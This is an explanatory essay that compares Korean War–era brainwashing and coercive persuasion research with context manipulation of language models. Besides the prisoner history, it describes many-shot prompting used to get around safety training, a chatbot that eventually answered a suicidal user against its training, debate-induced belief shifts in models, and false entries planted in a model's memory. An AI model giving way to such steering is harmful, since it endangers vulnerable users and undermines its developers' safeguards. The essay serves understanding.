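# Brainwashing, coercive persuasion and the Patty Hearst defense as analogies for manipulating an AI model through its context

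## What are coercive persuasion and context manipulation, and why compare them?

Coercive persuasion is the persuasion of people who cannot leave the situation. The social psychologist Edgar Schein used the term for what Chinese Communist jailers did to Western prisoners in the early 1950s, which most people called brainwashing. Context manipulation is a much newer practice that changes how a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, behaves through the text it processes during a conversation, without changing the model itself. Either process can lead a person or model to do things they would have refused to do at the outset.

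The first case is a composite soldier, based on details in *Brainwashing* (1960) by Schein, who had interviewed returning prisoners as an Army research psychologist. Chinese troops capture the soldier in Korea in the winter of 1950–51 and, to his surprise, congratulate him on his liberation. More than 40 percent of the prisoners die within half a year. In the spring his captors move him to a permanent camp on the Yalu River, where the food improves and daily political lectures begin. Men who cooperate get fresh fruit and cigarettes, and letters home go out only if they contain some propaganda for peace. After some months of this, he signs a petition for peace.

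In an example from OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), someone tells ChatGPT that they are thinking of suicide, and the AI model points them to a crisis hotline, as OpenAI trained it to do. After many messages over a long time, the model eventually gives an answer that goes against that training. The company conceded that in long exchanges "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in difficult long conversations about suicide and self-harm have since improved by 50% in internal tests, but it does not give the starting rate.

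The soldier's captors wanted his signature, whereas the person in distress was probably not trying to manipulate anything. The term "context manipulation" has to cover accidental cases as well as deliberate ones, because the mechanism in the model is the same in both.

### From "brainwashing" to "coercive persuasion"

The English word "brainwashing" is older than the Cold War, but its present sense is not. Merriam-Webster's *'Brainwashing'* reproduces a 1932 headline from Rochester, New York, about a "brain washing" that cured drug habits in six days. The political sense came from the Chinese *xǐ nǎo*, "wash brain". In January 1950 *The Times of India* described a schoolteacher's "brain-wash" before a large audience that included some of his pupils. He ran out of sins to confess after about ten minutes, but then had to carry on for two hours. Fred Shapiro (2014), in *Antedating of "Brainwashing"*,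 found from newspaper databases that the word then meant little more than a public confession of one's faults.

The American journalist Edward Hunter, who had worked in wartime intelligence and later with the CIA, gave the word "brainwashing" its larger meaning. He used it in the *Miami News* in September 1950 and then in a book, *Brain-Washing in Red China* (1951). The historian Daniel Pick writes in *The history of brainwashing* that Hunter "coined (or, more accurately, first popularised)" the term. Hunter meant an assault on the mind by enemy states, which combined ideology, medicine and psychology to destroy a person's beliefs and replace them with others. He was vague about how it worked and compared it to witchcraft.

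Others explained brainwashing by pointing to Pavlov's experiments on dogs, or to drugs and brain surgery. Meanwhile, people began using the word for almost anything. In 1955 *Harper's Magazine* complained that American children had been brainwashed into worshipping Davy Crockett.

The people who interviewed the prisoners found the term "brainwashing" of little use. Robert Jay Lifton's *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961) draws on his psychiatric research in Hong Kong in 1954 and 1955, with forty Western and Chinese subjects. It rejects both the image of an irresistible, magical method of control and the opposite myth, that American correspondents had made the whole thing up. Lifton's own term, thought reform, translates the official Chinese name of the program. The program combined confession, in which people exposed and renounced their past and present "evil", with re-education,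 which remade them in the Communist image. Its main targets were the Chinese themselves, in universities, offices, villages and prisons. Lifton regarded the program that soldiers met in Korea as an export version.

In *Coercive Persuasion*, Schein, Schneier and Barker (1961) dropped the word "brainwashing" because it did not fit the prisoners' experience. They studied American civilians whom the Chinese had imprisoned on the mainland, and interviewed fifteen of them. They found unusually intense and prolonged persuasion of people who could not get away. They wrote that the prisoners "were coerced into allowing themselves to be persuaded". They found no evidence of any connection with Pavlov, and no scientific program for emptying a mind and refilling it.

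In that phrase, the coercion is the confinement and the pressure to listen, while any change of mind is the prisoner's response to arguments and to other people. Schein and colleagues insisted that their subjects were not broken or psychotic, and that there was a real clash of beliefs in the cells. A person broken by captors may deserve quite different treatment from a court than a person persuaded by them.

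The CIA's anonymous *Book Review of Coercive Persuasion by Edgar H. Schein* called "brainwashing" a "misnomer". The review found no evidence that scientists had played any significant part in planning the methods, and said they had developed by trial and error from party practice and police procedure.

"Thought reform" refers to a specific historical program. "Coercive persuasion" refers to a kind of situation, and Schein and colleagues looked for parallels to it in non-Communist settings, so it is the more useful term for a comparison with machines. "Brainwashing" is best kept for the popular idea and for the legal claim that lawyers later made under that name.

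### Compliance and conversion

The word "brainwashing" blurs the question of whether the soldier believed in the petition he signed, and nearly all of the comparison depends on that question. Compliance is doing or saying what the captor or manipulator wants, whatever one believes. Conversion is a change of belief that lasts after the pressure ends. A man who signs to keep his rations has complied. So has a man who signs because he favors peace, as a prisoner in a Korean winter might well do, and sees no harm in signing.

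Schein thought that most collaboration in the camps was of this sort, done to survive, with virtually no ideological conversion. The civilians were harder to explain. When some of them crossed into Hong Kong after years in prison, they told reporters that they had been spies, that they had deserved their punishment and that the Chinese had treated them leniently. There was no evidence that any of them had spied.

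It is hard to tell from the outside whether a prisoner believes a statement he has signed or a confession he has made. The jailers had this trouble too. Schein and colleagues describe judges who would accept almost any honest confession, however absurd, but were outraged by one that the prisoner had made up to please them. The CIA's reviewer reported that the unresolved dispute was over how far prisoners really accepted the view pressed on them.

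The usual way to tell compliance from conversion is to remove the pressure and wait. Some prisoners repudiated their confessions as soon as they were released, which looks like compliance, while a few still held to them years later, which looks like conversion. Several of Schein's civilians fall in between. They seem to have meant what they said toward the end of their imprisonment, but once home they wondered how they could ever have believed it. They were not pretending, so this was more than compliance, but it did not last, so it was not conversion as defined above. This condition has no settled name, but it may be the closest human analogue to what happens to a model in a long conversation.

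### What changes in a model and what stays the same

A language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. It computes these probabilities using a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, the developer runs the model over an enormous quantity of writing, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights a little at a time to make the words that actually came next more probable. Further training on examples of good and bad replies makes the model respond like a helpful assistant. Safety training is the part of this that teaches it to decline certain requests and handle others with care, for instance by mentioning a hotline. After training, the weights stay fixed and are the same in every conversation.

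A model's context changes from one conversation to the next. It is all the text the model has when it produces its next words, including the developer's instructions, the user's messages, any documents, and the model's own earlier replies. Context can strongly affect what the model writes. If a prompt reads "sea: mer; bread: pain; cheese:", a capable model will continue with "fromage" without being told to translate into French. This is in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its context without further training.

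People can use the same ability to get around safety training. In many-shot prompting, someone fills the context with dozens or hundreds of examples of a behavior so that the model continues it. Persona drift, in which the model gradually moves away from its trained assistant character over a conversation, can happen without such examples.

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a notation for this. Let *x* be a question, *y* the model's answer and *c* the text that precedes the question. A shift in stated belief is then a change from p(*y* | *x*, ∅), the probability of the answer with no preceding text, to p(*y* | *x*, *c*), its probability after that text. The notation omits the weights because they are the same in both cases. OpenAI's word "degrade" is therefore a little misleading, since the model's training stays intact over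 a long conversation and the preceding text outweighs some of the training's effect.

Geng and colleagues use the term "stated" belief because they measure what a model answers when asked for its view, leaving open what, if anything, it believes internally. They separately measure which action it takes when given a task. GPT-5, a model from 2025, showed a 54.7% shift in its stated beliefs after ten rounds of debate. Models that only read long documents on a topic, with no one arguing with them, showed smaller shifts.

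All of this is lost when the conversation ends. Anthropic, another AI developer, wrote in a passage VentureBeat quoted that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before." The exception is anything the system has stored, which is usually more text. Anthropic has had coding agents (models that carry out long programming jobs) leave written material for the next session. OpenAI keeps "safety summaries," short notes about earlier warning signs, for a limited time and supplies them to later conversations when they are relevant to a serious risk.

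An AI model is like a man who forgets everything overnight and reads his own notes each morning. His character is the same every day, but anyone who can get a false page into his notebook can influence what he does the next day. Only new training would change the model's character, and that falls outside context manipulation.

### Two questions

Most serious crimes require mens rea (Latin for "guilty mind"), a mental state such as intent. Someone who takes a stranger's coat believing it is her own does not intend to steal, so she is not guilty of theft. An excuse is a different kind of defense, in which the defendant admits that the act was wrong but denies that she is to blame for it. Duress, for example, excuses someone who acted under a threat of death or serious injury, such as a bank clerk who opens the safe with a gun to her head.

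A brainwashed defendant, if there is such a person, can't easily claim that she lacked mens rea or acted under duress. She meant to do what she did, and perhaps nobody was threatening her at the time. She claims instead that her captors gave her the intention. Patty Hearst's lawyers drew on the prisoner research when they defended her on a bank robbery charge in 1976, and legal scholars later debated whether brainwashing should be a separate legal excuse.

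This comparison tries to apply what people learned from human captives to AI models. Writers such as Rebecca Lemov, a historian of science at Harvard, go in the opposite direction. In the *Harvard Gazette*'s *Brainwashing?* (2025), she applies the idea of brainwashing to the influence of chatbots and social media on people.

People seem harder to turn than models, since months in the Korean camps produced hardly any converts, while ten rounds of debate can change many of a model's answers. But this compares conversion in people with what may be only compliance in models, and the camps also produced plenty of compliance. The comparison also depends on what counts as the end of the pressure. A released prisoner still remembers the camp, whereas a model starts a new conversation with no memory of the old one. If the old conversation continues, all of the manipulator's text is still there.

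One reason to compare them is to ask whether the case for excusing a brainwashed person also applies to a manipulated model. Models don't stand trial, but when one does something harmful at the end of a long conversation, people have to decide whether the fault lies with the user who steered it, the developer, or the model's own dispositions, and whether the model is fit to keep working. A defendant who pleads brainwashing appeals to the person she was before her capture. A model's nearest equivalent to that earlier self is its weights, which the conversation did not change. One could take this as grounds for leniency, since the model is the same as before. One could equally say that the weights already made it ready to give way, and that this readiness is present in every other conversation it is having.

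## How did thought reform work on prisoners?

Popular accounts of brainwashing confuse two settings. On the Chinese mainland, the police arrested several hundred Western missionaries, businessmen and other professionals and put them through thought reform in prison. In North Korea, the Chinese army held several thousand United Nations soldiers in camps and gave them a diluted version of the same program. Schein doubted that the Chinese arrested any Westerner in order to reform him. Reform was a routine part of prison for Chinese inmates too, and in the camps it was less important than getting propaganda from the prisoners.

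### The prisons

Lifton gives a detailed account of a French physician imprisoned in Shanghai, whom he calls Dr. Charles Vincent. Schein found the most thorough reform in Peking, but the routine was much the same in both cities.

Vincent had practiced medicine in China for twenty years when five men with revolvers stopped him on the street and showed him a warrant. They put him in a bare cell, eight feet by twelve, with eight Chinese prisoners who were well advanced in their own reform and hoped to earn credit toward release by reforming him. In a practice called "struggle", which was officially meant to help him, the prisoners sat him in the middle of the floor and took turns shouting that he was a spy and must confess.

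Nobody told Vincent what he had done. The judge said that the government never arrested an innocent man, so Vincent had to say what his crime was. Schein explains that this reflected a doctrine of "objective" guilt, under which anything that might ultimately have harmed the Chinese people was a crime, even if the prisoner had meant no harm or had only thought of doing it. Anyone born outside the working class was presumed to have picked up harmful attitudes.

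The first interrogation lasted ten hours, until six in the morning. When Vincent still denied everything, the judge had guards handcuff him behind his back and then chain his ankles. He ate from a bowl like a dog, and his cellmates had to open his trousers when he needed to urinate. To get the chains removed, he invented an American spy ring and said he belonged to it, but he could not keep the details straight and the judge rejected the story. The next night he began to recount every conversation he could remember from his twenty years in China. His captors did not let him sleep for eight days and nights. By the end, if the judge suggested that he had passed on a hundred pieces of intelligence, he agreed.

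Much of the violence in these prisons came from other prisoners. *Communist Interrogation and Indoctrination of "Enemies of the State"* (Hinkle and Wolff, 1956) reports that interrogators and guards usually obeyed rules against beating prisoners. But they let inmates take a cellmate's food, keep him awake, make him stand all day and beat him, and stepped in only when his life was in danger. They also told the cellmates how each interrogation had gone, and the cellmates treated him more mildly if the interrogator was pleased.

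After about two months, Vincent started to learn the approved way of describing his past. He had once told an American reporter that he had seen the Communist army's horse-drawn artillery, and in his confession this became military intelligence. He had told another acquaintance the price of shoes, and this became economic intelligence. Both conversations had really taken place, and only their meaning changed. According to Schein, the authorities usually wanted the prisoner to see that what he had actually done was criminal from "the people's standpoint", rather than to make up a crime. Hinkle and Wolff found that some interrogators nevertheless insisted on logical absurdities, out of ignorance or clumsiness, and that prisoners tended to balk at these or take them back.

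Officials then removed the chains, spoke to Vincent kindly, let him sleep and told him that he could go home if he confessed fully and reformed. He rewrote the whole confession several times with their guidance. Three times he objected that he had not done something, and each time they chained him again for two or three days. Three weeks into this milder period he joined the cell's study sessions, which took up ten to sixteen hours a day. One inmate read aloud from a Communist text, and everyone else had to give an opinion on it and criticize the others' opinions.

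Schein thought a bond with a cellmate finally brought the prisoner relief. The prisoner slowly realized that his cellmates believed in what they were doing and were trying to reform themselves too. He felt guilty for having hated them and started trying to see things as they did. Usually one of them was enough like him, in background or temperament, to serve as a guide. Once he could see how an innocent letter about a trip through farm country might help an enemy, he could confess "sincerely", and the people who had reviled him for months accepted him. He might still rewrite the confession half a dozen times before the judges accepted it. A court then sentenced him, usually to about the time he had already served, and expelled him from China.

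Schein guessed that no more than about fifty Westerners went through all of this. Many of the rest experienced reform as a dull daily ritual, and some spent their imprisonment in solitary confinement.

### The camps in Korea

Chinese officers met new prisoners with a speech about leniency, telling them that they were misguided men whom capitalists had tricked into fighting. They said that a prisoner who studied and cooperated would be a brother in a common cause, and that one who refused deserved harsh treatment. During the deadly first winter, the captors blamed the lack of food and medicine on American bombing and were always sympathetic about it. Schein thought this sympathy was itself harmful because it denied the prisoners an enemy to unite against.

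In the permanent camps, the Chinese began breaking up the prisoners as a group. They moved the officers out first and the sergeants and corporals later, saying that rank meant nothing under Communism. They generally put men of the lowest rank, or men willing to cooperate, in charge of the remaining squads. Even before this, they would tell a senior officer to sign a peace petition and order his men to sign it, or the whole group would be punished. If he tried to bargain, he looked like a collaborator to the officers below him, who then stopped obeying him.

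Informers also damaged trust among prisoners. The Chinese often revealed that they knew about a private conversation, so no prisoner could be sure of his best friend. An interrogator might show a man military information in a comrade's handwriting. The comrade had perhaps only copied it from a manual the Chinese already owned, but the man did not know that. The Chinese delivered letters from home only if they contained bad news or nothing of interest. A prisoner who asked about his mail was usually told there was none, and could conclude that his family had given him up.

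Some of the demands were very small. Soon after arriving, most men had to sign a long list of camp rules. Months later the commandant might call one of them in and accuse him of spitting in a forbidden place, as if it were a serious crime. The man could avoid punishment by criticizing himself in front of his squad or company. Prisoners usually worked enough slang into these speeches to make fun of them, but seeing a man humiliate himself still affected the others.

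Men who resisted got less food and medicine, and those who persisted went to a separate compound with hard labor. The camp newspapers offered food as prizes for essays, and the most pro-Communist essay always won. Men the Chinese considered "progressive" wore a peace dove on their lapels and could move about freely. These privileges could matter a lot to someone who had never had much status at home.

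Prisoners had to attend daily lectures, followed by discussions supervised by a Chinese political worker or a "progressive". Much of the material was crude. One lecturer told his American audience that very few of them owned cars. The theme of peace was more effective, since many of the men were unsure why they were in Korea.

Most prisoners withdrew into themselves, and Schein thought this isolation damaged their judgment. People normally check a doubtful decision by talking it over, but a man who trusted nobody had no good way to find out whether a petition or a radio message would look disloyal at home. Schein considered much of the collaboration unwitting or short-sighted.

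### Unfreezing, changing and the group

Schein divided the change in a prisoner into stages. The first, unfreezing, weakens whatever keeps a person's attitudes as they are. It makes him ready to change but does not determine what he will change into. Hunger, cold and lost sleep wore down the prisoner's body, and the ban on letters cut him off from people who shared his views. His cellmates refused to see him as a doctor or a missionary and would accept him only as a criminal. They also attacked his values, often by showing that he had not lived up to them. They pointed out to priests that Christian missions employed Chinese as cooks and houseboys, and they treated it as bourgeois selfishness when a prisoner took up too much room on the sleeping floor.

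In the second stage, changing, the prisoner discovers that adopting the people's standpoint solves the problems the prison has created for him. Whether the change lasts depends on later integration, in which the new attitudes have to fit with his other values and people at home have to support them. So a prison could carry out its methods successfully and still have no control over whether the change lasted.

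The stages help explain why almost no soldier converted. The camps did a good deal of unfreezing, but a prisoner there had no cell full of sincere reformers to identify with. However, the stages are easy to apply after the fact, because if a man did not change, one can always say that his captors had not unfrozen him enough.

Schein had several reasons for crediting the group rather than drugs or the conditioning that the Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov used on dogs. He noted that Soviet psychologists often used Pavlovian language in unrelated work because Stalin's government favored it, which made Pavlov's influence look larger than it was. Soviet police also did nearly the opposite of the Chinese and isolated prisoners completely.

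The Chinese method grew out of the Communist Party's political work, not laboratory research. During the civil war the party was too weak to rely on force, so it learned to win over peasants and captured enemy soldiers. In the 1940s it ran a reform campaign among its own members, using group discussion, self-criticism and rewards for confessing. Prisons in Peking used much the same procedure a decade later.

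Schein also described how a group of cellmates could put more pressure on a prisoner than a single interrogator could. With several people watching all day, at least one was likely to see through any pretense. Their agreement also made them harder to resist, because it is harder to dismiss everyone in the room as mistaken than one or two opponents. Here Schein relied on Solomon Asch's 1951 experiments, in which people judged the lengths of lines after hearing a group of Asch's confederates give an obviously wrong answer. Schein overstated the effect when he called such unanimity virtually impossible to resist, since most of the answers in Asch's experiments were still correct. But Asch's subjects were under this pressure for less than an hour and could then go home.

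His other evidence is that almost all the successful cases came from Peking, where the group cells were most intense, while many prisoners elsewhere never entered such a cell. This fits his view but does not prove it, because the effect of the cells is hard to separate from other differences. The Peking staff were more skilled and more motivated than those in other prisons. Some foreigners in Peking had also seen the Communists take over the city in an orderly way, and Schein thought such people were easier to influence than those who had watched the violence of land reform in the countryside.

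### Lifton's steps and themes

Lifton considered the prisoner's sense of identity central to thought reform. He divided the process into twelve steps, which he thought everyone experienced to some degree, though no one responded fully to all of them.

1. Assault upon identity. The captors tell the doctor that he is not really a doctor, and the priest that his religion is a cloak for spying.
2. Establishment of guilt. The prisoner comes to feel that he deserves punishment, without knowing for what.
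3. Self-betrayal. He denounces friends and colleagues, and with them the life he used to lead.
4. Breaking point. He fears annihilation, and some prisoners have delusions or try to kill themselves.
5. Leniency and opportunity. Sudden kindness shows him a way out.
6. Compulsion to confess. He wants to tell everything, and begins to play the repentant sinner.
7. Channelling of guilt. He attaches his vague sense of guilt to particular acts, such as mentioning the price of shoes.
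8. Logical dishonoring. He learns to find fault with his whole life by his own standards. One instructor reminded a priest that Christ came to serve, and then asked who made the priest's bed.
9. Progress and harmony. The group accepts him, and he enjoys belonging to it.
10. Final confession. He produces a version that satisfies the officials and that he at least partly believes.
11. Rebirth. He becomes a doctor or priest again, but one in sympathy with Communism.
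12. Release. He goes back to a world that questions everything he has just learned, and he trusts neither side.

A prisoner's confession usually began as an honest account, turned into wild invention, then became a distorted version of real events, and ended as something short. A Catholic missionary whom Lifton calls Father Luca produced an enormous amount of self-accusation, but his final confession was two brief paragraphs about his dealings with another priest and some "illegal" church activities, the crimes the officials had picked out at the start. Lifton thought the process took so long because the officials wanted Luca to make their accusation himself and to mean it. He noticed that prisoners experienced each new version as their own discovery. Luca and Vincent both thought that moving from invention to exaggeration had been a clever tactic of theirs, and only later realized that their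 captors' handling had made it inevitable.

Lifton got these accounts from interviews with the men themselves. He began interviewing Vincent five days after Vincent left China, when he was still frightened and confused. The accounts of what happened are probably more reliable than Lifton's interpretation of them. It is hard to establish from interviews whether a man really felt guilty before he learned to say so, and Lifton's Freudian training inclined him to think that the guilt was already there.

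Lifton also listed eight themes for judging whether an environment resembles thought reform. The basic one is milieu control, the control of all communication, including, as far as possible, what a person says to himself. In Vincent's cell, the other prisoners wrote down his every word, movement and facial expression and passed the notes to the authorities, and the only reading material came from Communist sources. Lifton thought such control is never complete, because some outside information always gets in. Control over a language model's context comes closer to being complete, because the model has no other information apart from its weights.

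The other seven themes are more ideological. In mystical manipulation, the leaders stage events that seem spontaneous and claim a higher purpose for them. Under the demand for purity, the group divides the world into absolute good and evil, and in the cult of confession it claims a right to everyone's private thoughts. The group treats its doctrine as a "sacred science", both holy and scientifically certain. It "loads" the language with stock phrases that cut off argument, such as "bourgeois mentality" in China. Doctrine comes before personal experience, so people revise their memories to fit it. Finally, the group decides who has a right to exist, which Lifton called the dispensing of existence.

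In a 1989 preface, Lifton recalled hearing that deprogrammers, who try to get people out of cults, were using this chapter, and that cult leaders were also studying it, apparently to show that it did not apply to them. Both uses are possible because the themes come in degrees, and Lifton admitted that many fairly moderate groups show some of them. The themes also describe an environment without settling how it affects a particular person, which mattered when Lifton testified at Hearst's trial.

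### Police methods and learned compliance

Lawrence Hinkle and Harold Wolff, physicians at Cornell, examined former prisoners while consulting for the Defense Department. According to Bryn Mawr College's *Intelligence & Warfare*, the CIA commissioned their study after being shocked by the public confessions of prisoners in Communist countries. Hinkle and Wolff traced the methods to the secret police of the Russian tsars. The Soviet police adopted and refined them, and after 1949 Soviet advisers helped train the Chinese. Schein put more weight on the Chinese party's own history of persuasion, but like him, Hinkle and Wolff found no sign of scientists behind the methods.

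Hinkle and Wolff thought the methods worked by frustrating the prisoner. In their account, a person under pressure first tries every sensible way out. If nothing works, he becomes agitated and tries things at random, then repeats one useless response, and finally gives up and depends on anyone who offers help. The repeated rejection of confessions fits this explanation, because it ensured that nothing the prisoner tried would work. Hinkle and Wolff compared the prisoner at this point to a desperate psychiatric patient and the interrogator to his therapist. In the Chinese cell, the group took the interrogator's role. They thought a prisoner generally changed his attitudes only as much as he needed to relieve the pressure.

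The CIA's *Brainwashing from a Psychological Viewpoint* (1956) also rules out scientists, drugs and hypnosis. This adds little independent support, because it covers the methods under nearly the same headings and in nearly the same order as Hinkle and Wolff. Its anonymous writers were more worried about the future, because they thought that the police had not yet made full use of the psychology involved and that anyone who took the trouble to understand it could "re-educate" a prisoner against his will. They included a hypothetical schedule to show how, which they distinguished from their account of what the Communists had done.

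In *Communist Attempts to Elicit False Confessions from Air Force Prisoners of War* (1957), Albert Biderman, a social scientist who worked for the US Air Force, drew on interviews with the 235 airmen whom the Chinese returned after the Korean War. About half of them had faced such attempts. Biderman argued that the captors had two separate tasks, to make a prisoner compliant and to teach him what compliance consisted of.

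For the first task, Biderman listed eight methods. Isolation deprived the prisoner of support and made him dependent on his interrogator. A bare cell, with darkness or constant bright light, kept his attention on his predicament. Hunger, illness and lack of sleep weakened his ability to resist. The captors also used threats, occasional favors, displays of total power, and filth and insults. Finally, they enforced trivial demands, like the camp rule about spitting, which made obeying a habit.

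Biderman deliberately left physical torture off the list. Violence was rarely part of systematic attempts to get confessions, and attempts that used it were particularly likely to fail. Interrogators did better by making a man stand at attention, in one case day and night for a week with short breaks. The pain then seemed to come from the prisoner's own effort, so he was fighting himself. By continuing to stand, he was also assuming that his captors would do something worse if he stopped, which was often untrue, and afterward he would have to admit that nobody had touched him.

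The teaching was harder, because the interrogators wanted more than a signature. The prisoner had to describe his crime in detail, present it as part of an American conspiracy, show remorse and thank his captors for their patience. The Communist system did not let interrogators spell this out, so the prisoner had to guess. His story also had to agree with those that other prisoners were inventing under the same pressure. Some airmen who seemed to be holding out had just not worked out what the interrogator wanted, and many who did work it out found this gratifying. North Korean interrogators, who said what they wanted, got false confessions faster.

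In Biderman's account, a prisoner could go a long way toward the ideal confession by learning a part, without changing his beliefs. This fits the airmen, whom the Chinese often kept alone with an interrogator. It does not explain the civilians who still called themselves spies after reaching Hong Kong, where they had no interrogator to satisfy. Their behavior seems to require something like Schein's account, in which the prisoner came to care what his cellmates thought and began to judge himself as they did.

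## How many prisoners were changed, and for how long?

Biderman thought that a prisoner could learn to act repentant without believing it, and Schein thought that some prisoners came to believe it. Both may be right about different people, so it matters how many there were of each. For the soldiers in Korea, counts cover thousands of men, but the people who made them disagreed about what they were counting. For the civilians in Chinese prisons, there are long interviews with a few dozen people and hardly any counts.

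### The soldiers who came home

According to the Defense Advisory Committee on Prisoners of War's report *POW The Fight Continues After the Battle* (1955), the enemy captured 7,190 Americans in Korea, and 2,730 of them died in captivity. Military intelligence agencies screened the 4,428 who came back. They questioned the conduct of 565 men, then cleared 373 or dropped the investigation. That left 192 men, about one survivor in 23, chargeable with serious offenses against the United States or other prisoners. By July 1955 courts-martial had convicted six of them, and 112 cases were still open.

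The 192 cases are little evidence of what anyone believed. In one of them, 180 fellow prisoners accused an officer of making anti-American speeches, teaching classes in Communism, informing on them and hoarding food. A man could do all of that for better rations. The committee thought the share of sincere converts was "infinitesimal", but it was also trying to calm the public. It pointed out that police had arrested and fingerprinted one American in fifteen, which is a weak comparison because the civilian figure covers any alleged crime over a lifetime.

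*The Code of Conduct* (Wolters, 1971), a Naval War College thesis, summarizes a study in which an Army research team under Julius Segal reviewed the personal histories and camp conduct of all 3,323 Army returnees and sorted them into three groups. "Participators", 15 percent, had been recommended for court-martial or dishonorable discharge. "Resisters", 5 percent, had been recommended for a decoration or had carried out at least two distinct acts of resistance. The other 80 percent were "middle men", whose records showed little or nothing bad, or were contradictory. Fifteen percent is roughly 500 soldiers, well over twice the number of men from all the services whom the committee listed as chargeable, so evidently many of the recommendations were not acted on.

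Segal's team then compared 238 participators, 138 resisters and 203 middle men. Participators and resisters did not differ significantly in age, schooling, civilian job, religion, home region, rank or length of service, but the resisters had suffered most of the captors' abuse. More than three quarters of the participators had faced little or no physical abuse or threat of it, more than a third had faced none at all, and only 3 percent had been severely mistreated.

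This is the reverse of the popular picture, in which torture breaks a man and he then collaborates. Wolters gives the obvious explanation, that the abuse was usually a punishment for resisting. Threats may still have worked, because a man who gave in at the first one needed no further persuasion and would appear in Segal's figures as someone the captors had hardly touched. The figures also cannot show how many men cooperated because they had seen what happened to resisters.

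Rewards separated the groups much more sharply. Promises of reward influenced 92 percent of the participators, while 90 percent of the resisters were not influenced. Some of this gap probably comes from how the groups were defined, since a man who cooperated and ate better will look like a man who responded to rewards. However, the men's health gives some independent support for a real difference. Participators came home in better physical condition than resisters, though they had been no healthier when captured. Resisters came home with fewer neurotic symptoms.

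Segal's results suggest that the captors got cooperation by appealing to material wants and had little success with ideas. Schein agreed that ideas had little effect, but he attributed most collaboration to survival rather than opportunism. They may disagree less than it appears, because to a starving prisoner extra food is both a bribe and a way to stay alive, and a later record of which prisoners accepted it will not show why they did.

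The middle men had less education and military experience than the others and scored lower on intelligence tests. They were less often married and more often alone in the camps. The captors hardly rewarded or punished them. They fit Schein's description of the typical prisoner, who withdrew, gave the Chinese only as much as he had to and avoided helping their propaganda. This withdrawal continued for a while after release. Schein and his colleagues tested returning prisoners and found them emotionally constricted, unwilling to get involved with other people and in some cases intellectually impaired. Some took weeks or months to feel comfortable in close relationships again.

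### What counted as collaboration

Schein reported that estimates of the share of American prisoners who collaborated ranged from 10 to 70 percent, depending on the criterion, and he thought such statistics were close to meaningless. The figures for these prisoners support his view.

| Measure | Share of returned prisoners | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction by court-martial, as of July 1955 | 6 of 4,428 (0.1%) | Defense Advisory Committee on Prisoners of War |
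| Chargeable with serious offenses | 192 of 4,428 (4%) | Defense Advisory Committee on Prisoners of War |
| Conduct in question at the first screening | 565 of 4,428 (13%) | Defense Advisory Committee on Prisoners of War |
| Recommendation for court-martial or dishonorable discharge (Army only) | 15% of 3,323 | Segal's study, in Wolters |
| Informing or making propaganda | Nearly a third | Wolters |
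| Any cooperation that helped Chinese propaganda | Over 70% | Wolters |

The count is higher still if it includes every prisoner who told interrogators more than his name, rank, service number and date of birth, which is all a prisoner of war has to give. The committee found that only a handful of men in Korea had said nothing more. Men were also judged differently for the same act. Major General William Dean admitted writing and signing two documents that the Communists could have used for propaganda, and he came home a hero. A Marine colonel who signed one confession had to defend his conduct in a military proceeding.

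Biderman attacked the large estimates in a book on the prisoners, *March to Calumny* (1963). According to Time's review, *Collaboration in Korea*, he argued that military officials had put out gross exaggerations because they wanted to prove that the Army needed more discipline, and that the Americans in Korea had behaved about as well as prisoners generally do. Wolters reports that early in the war more than 70 percent of *The New York Times*'s items about prisoners concerned atrocities against them, but that by 1954 more than 76 percent concerned the prisoners' own misbehavior.

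The best single figure for compliance under heavy pressure comes from the false confessions to germ warfare. Of 78 Americans whose captors used duress to try to make them confess, 38 signed and 40 did not. The figure is useful because each man faced a definite demand and a signature is easy to recognize. But the group was small, the duress varied from man to man, and a signature is not evidence that the signer believed the confession.

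### Who was asking, and who had died

Nearly all of this information comes from what returning soldiers told their own side. The intelligence screening could lead to a court-martial, and men who had helped the enemy voluntarily could not claim the special compensation for time in captivity. A returning prisoner therefore had good reason to say that he had acted under pressure, rather than that a lecture on Wall Street had convinced him. The scientists were also part of the military. The Bureau of Social Science Research's *Roles—Not Rules for the POW* (1963) records that Schein was an Army captain doing research at Walter Reed Hospital.

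These conditions must have hidden some changes of belief, but probably not many active Communists, because the men were quite willing to accuse one another. The counts more likely missed prisoners who came home with a somewhat better opinion of China or a worse one of the war and kept it to themselves.

Every percentage above leaves out the 38 percent of captives who died. (Schein's figure of more than 40 percent fits with this if it refers mainly to men captured in the first winter.) The 192 chargeable men are 4 percent of the survivors but under 3 percent of all the Americans captured. The Chinese gave better food and medicine to men who cooperated, so men who refused may have died at a higher rate, which would make the survivors more cooperative than the prisoners as a whole. Schein also thought the memory of that first winter made the later pressure work, because it had taught the prisoners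 that their captors were willing to let them die.

These objections affect estimates of how many prisoners complied more than estimates of how many were converted. Most of the deaths came before the permanent camps and their daily lectures, so few of the men who died had heard the lectures long enough to be persuaded. Schein, the committee and Biderman had different interests in the matter, but none of them thought many of the soldiers had become Communists.

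### The twenty-one who stayed

After the armistice, 21 Americans, about one in every 200 surviving American prisoners, refused to go home and went to China. Newspapers treated them as the clearest proof of brainwashing. The committee thought that few of them were sincere converts and that opportunism and fear of reprisal had influenced some of the others. Several were accused of informing on fellow prisoners, so they had reason to fear returning with the others. The committee could not interview the men, who were in China, and it had an interest in finding that Communism had persuaded nobody. Its explanation is plausible for the accused informers but does not account for all 21.

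Most of the 21 left China over the following dozen years or so, and a few settled there for good. Clarence Adams, a Black soldier from the segregated South, stayed for twelve years before leaving. A man in his position might have expected a better life in China without any change in his political beliefs. His going home doesn't clearly show that a belief had ended either, since he may have been homesick or tired of China and still have thought as he did in 1953. Those who stayed continued to live under the government that had held them captive, so the pressure on them never ended as it did for other prisoners.

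Far more prisoners held by the UN refused to go home. Hamblen, in *The UNCREG Story*, a booklet from the United Nations Command's repatriation group in late 1953, says that 15,000 of more than 20,000 Chinese prisoners had said they would forcibly resist being sent back. Hamblen took this as a rejection of Communism. If refusing repatriation measured conversion, the UN camps would have been well over a hundred times better at converting prisoners than the Chinese ones, which is hard to believe. The Chinese army had absorbed many soldiers from the defeated Nationalist side, so some of these prisoners may have been returning to an old loyalty. Others may have feared punishment at home or their fellow prisoners.

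### A program the captors gave up

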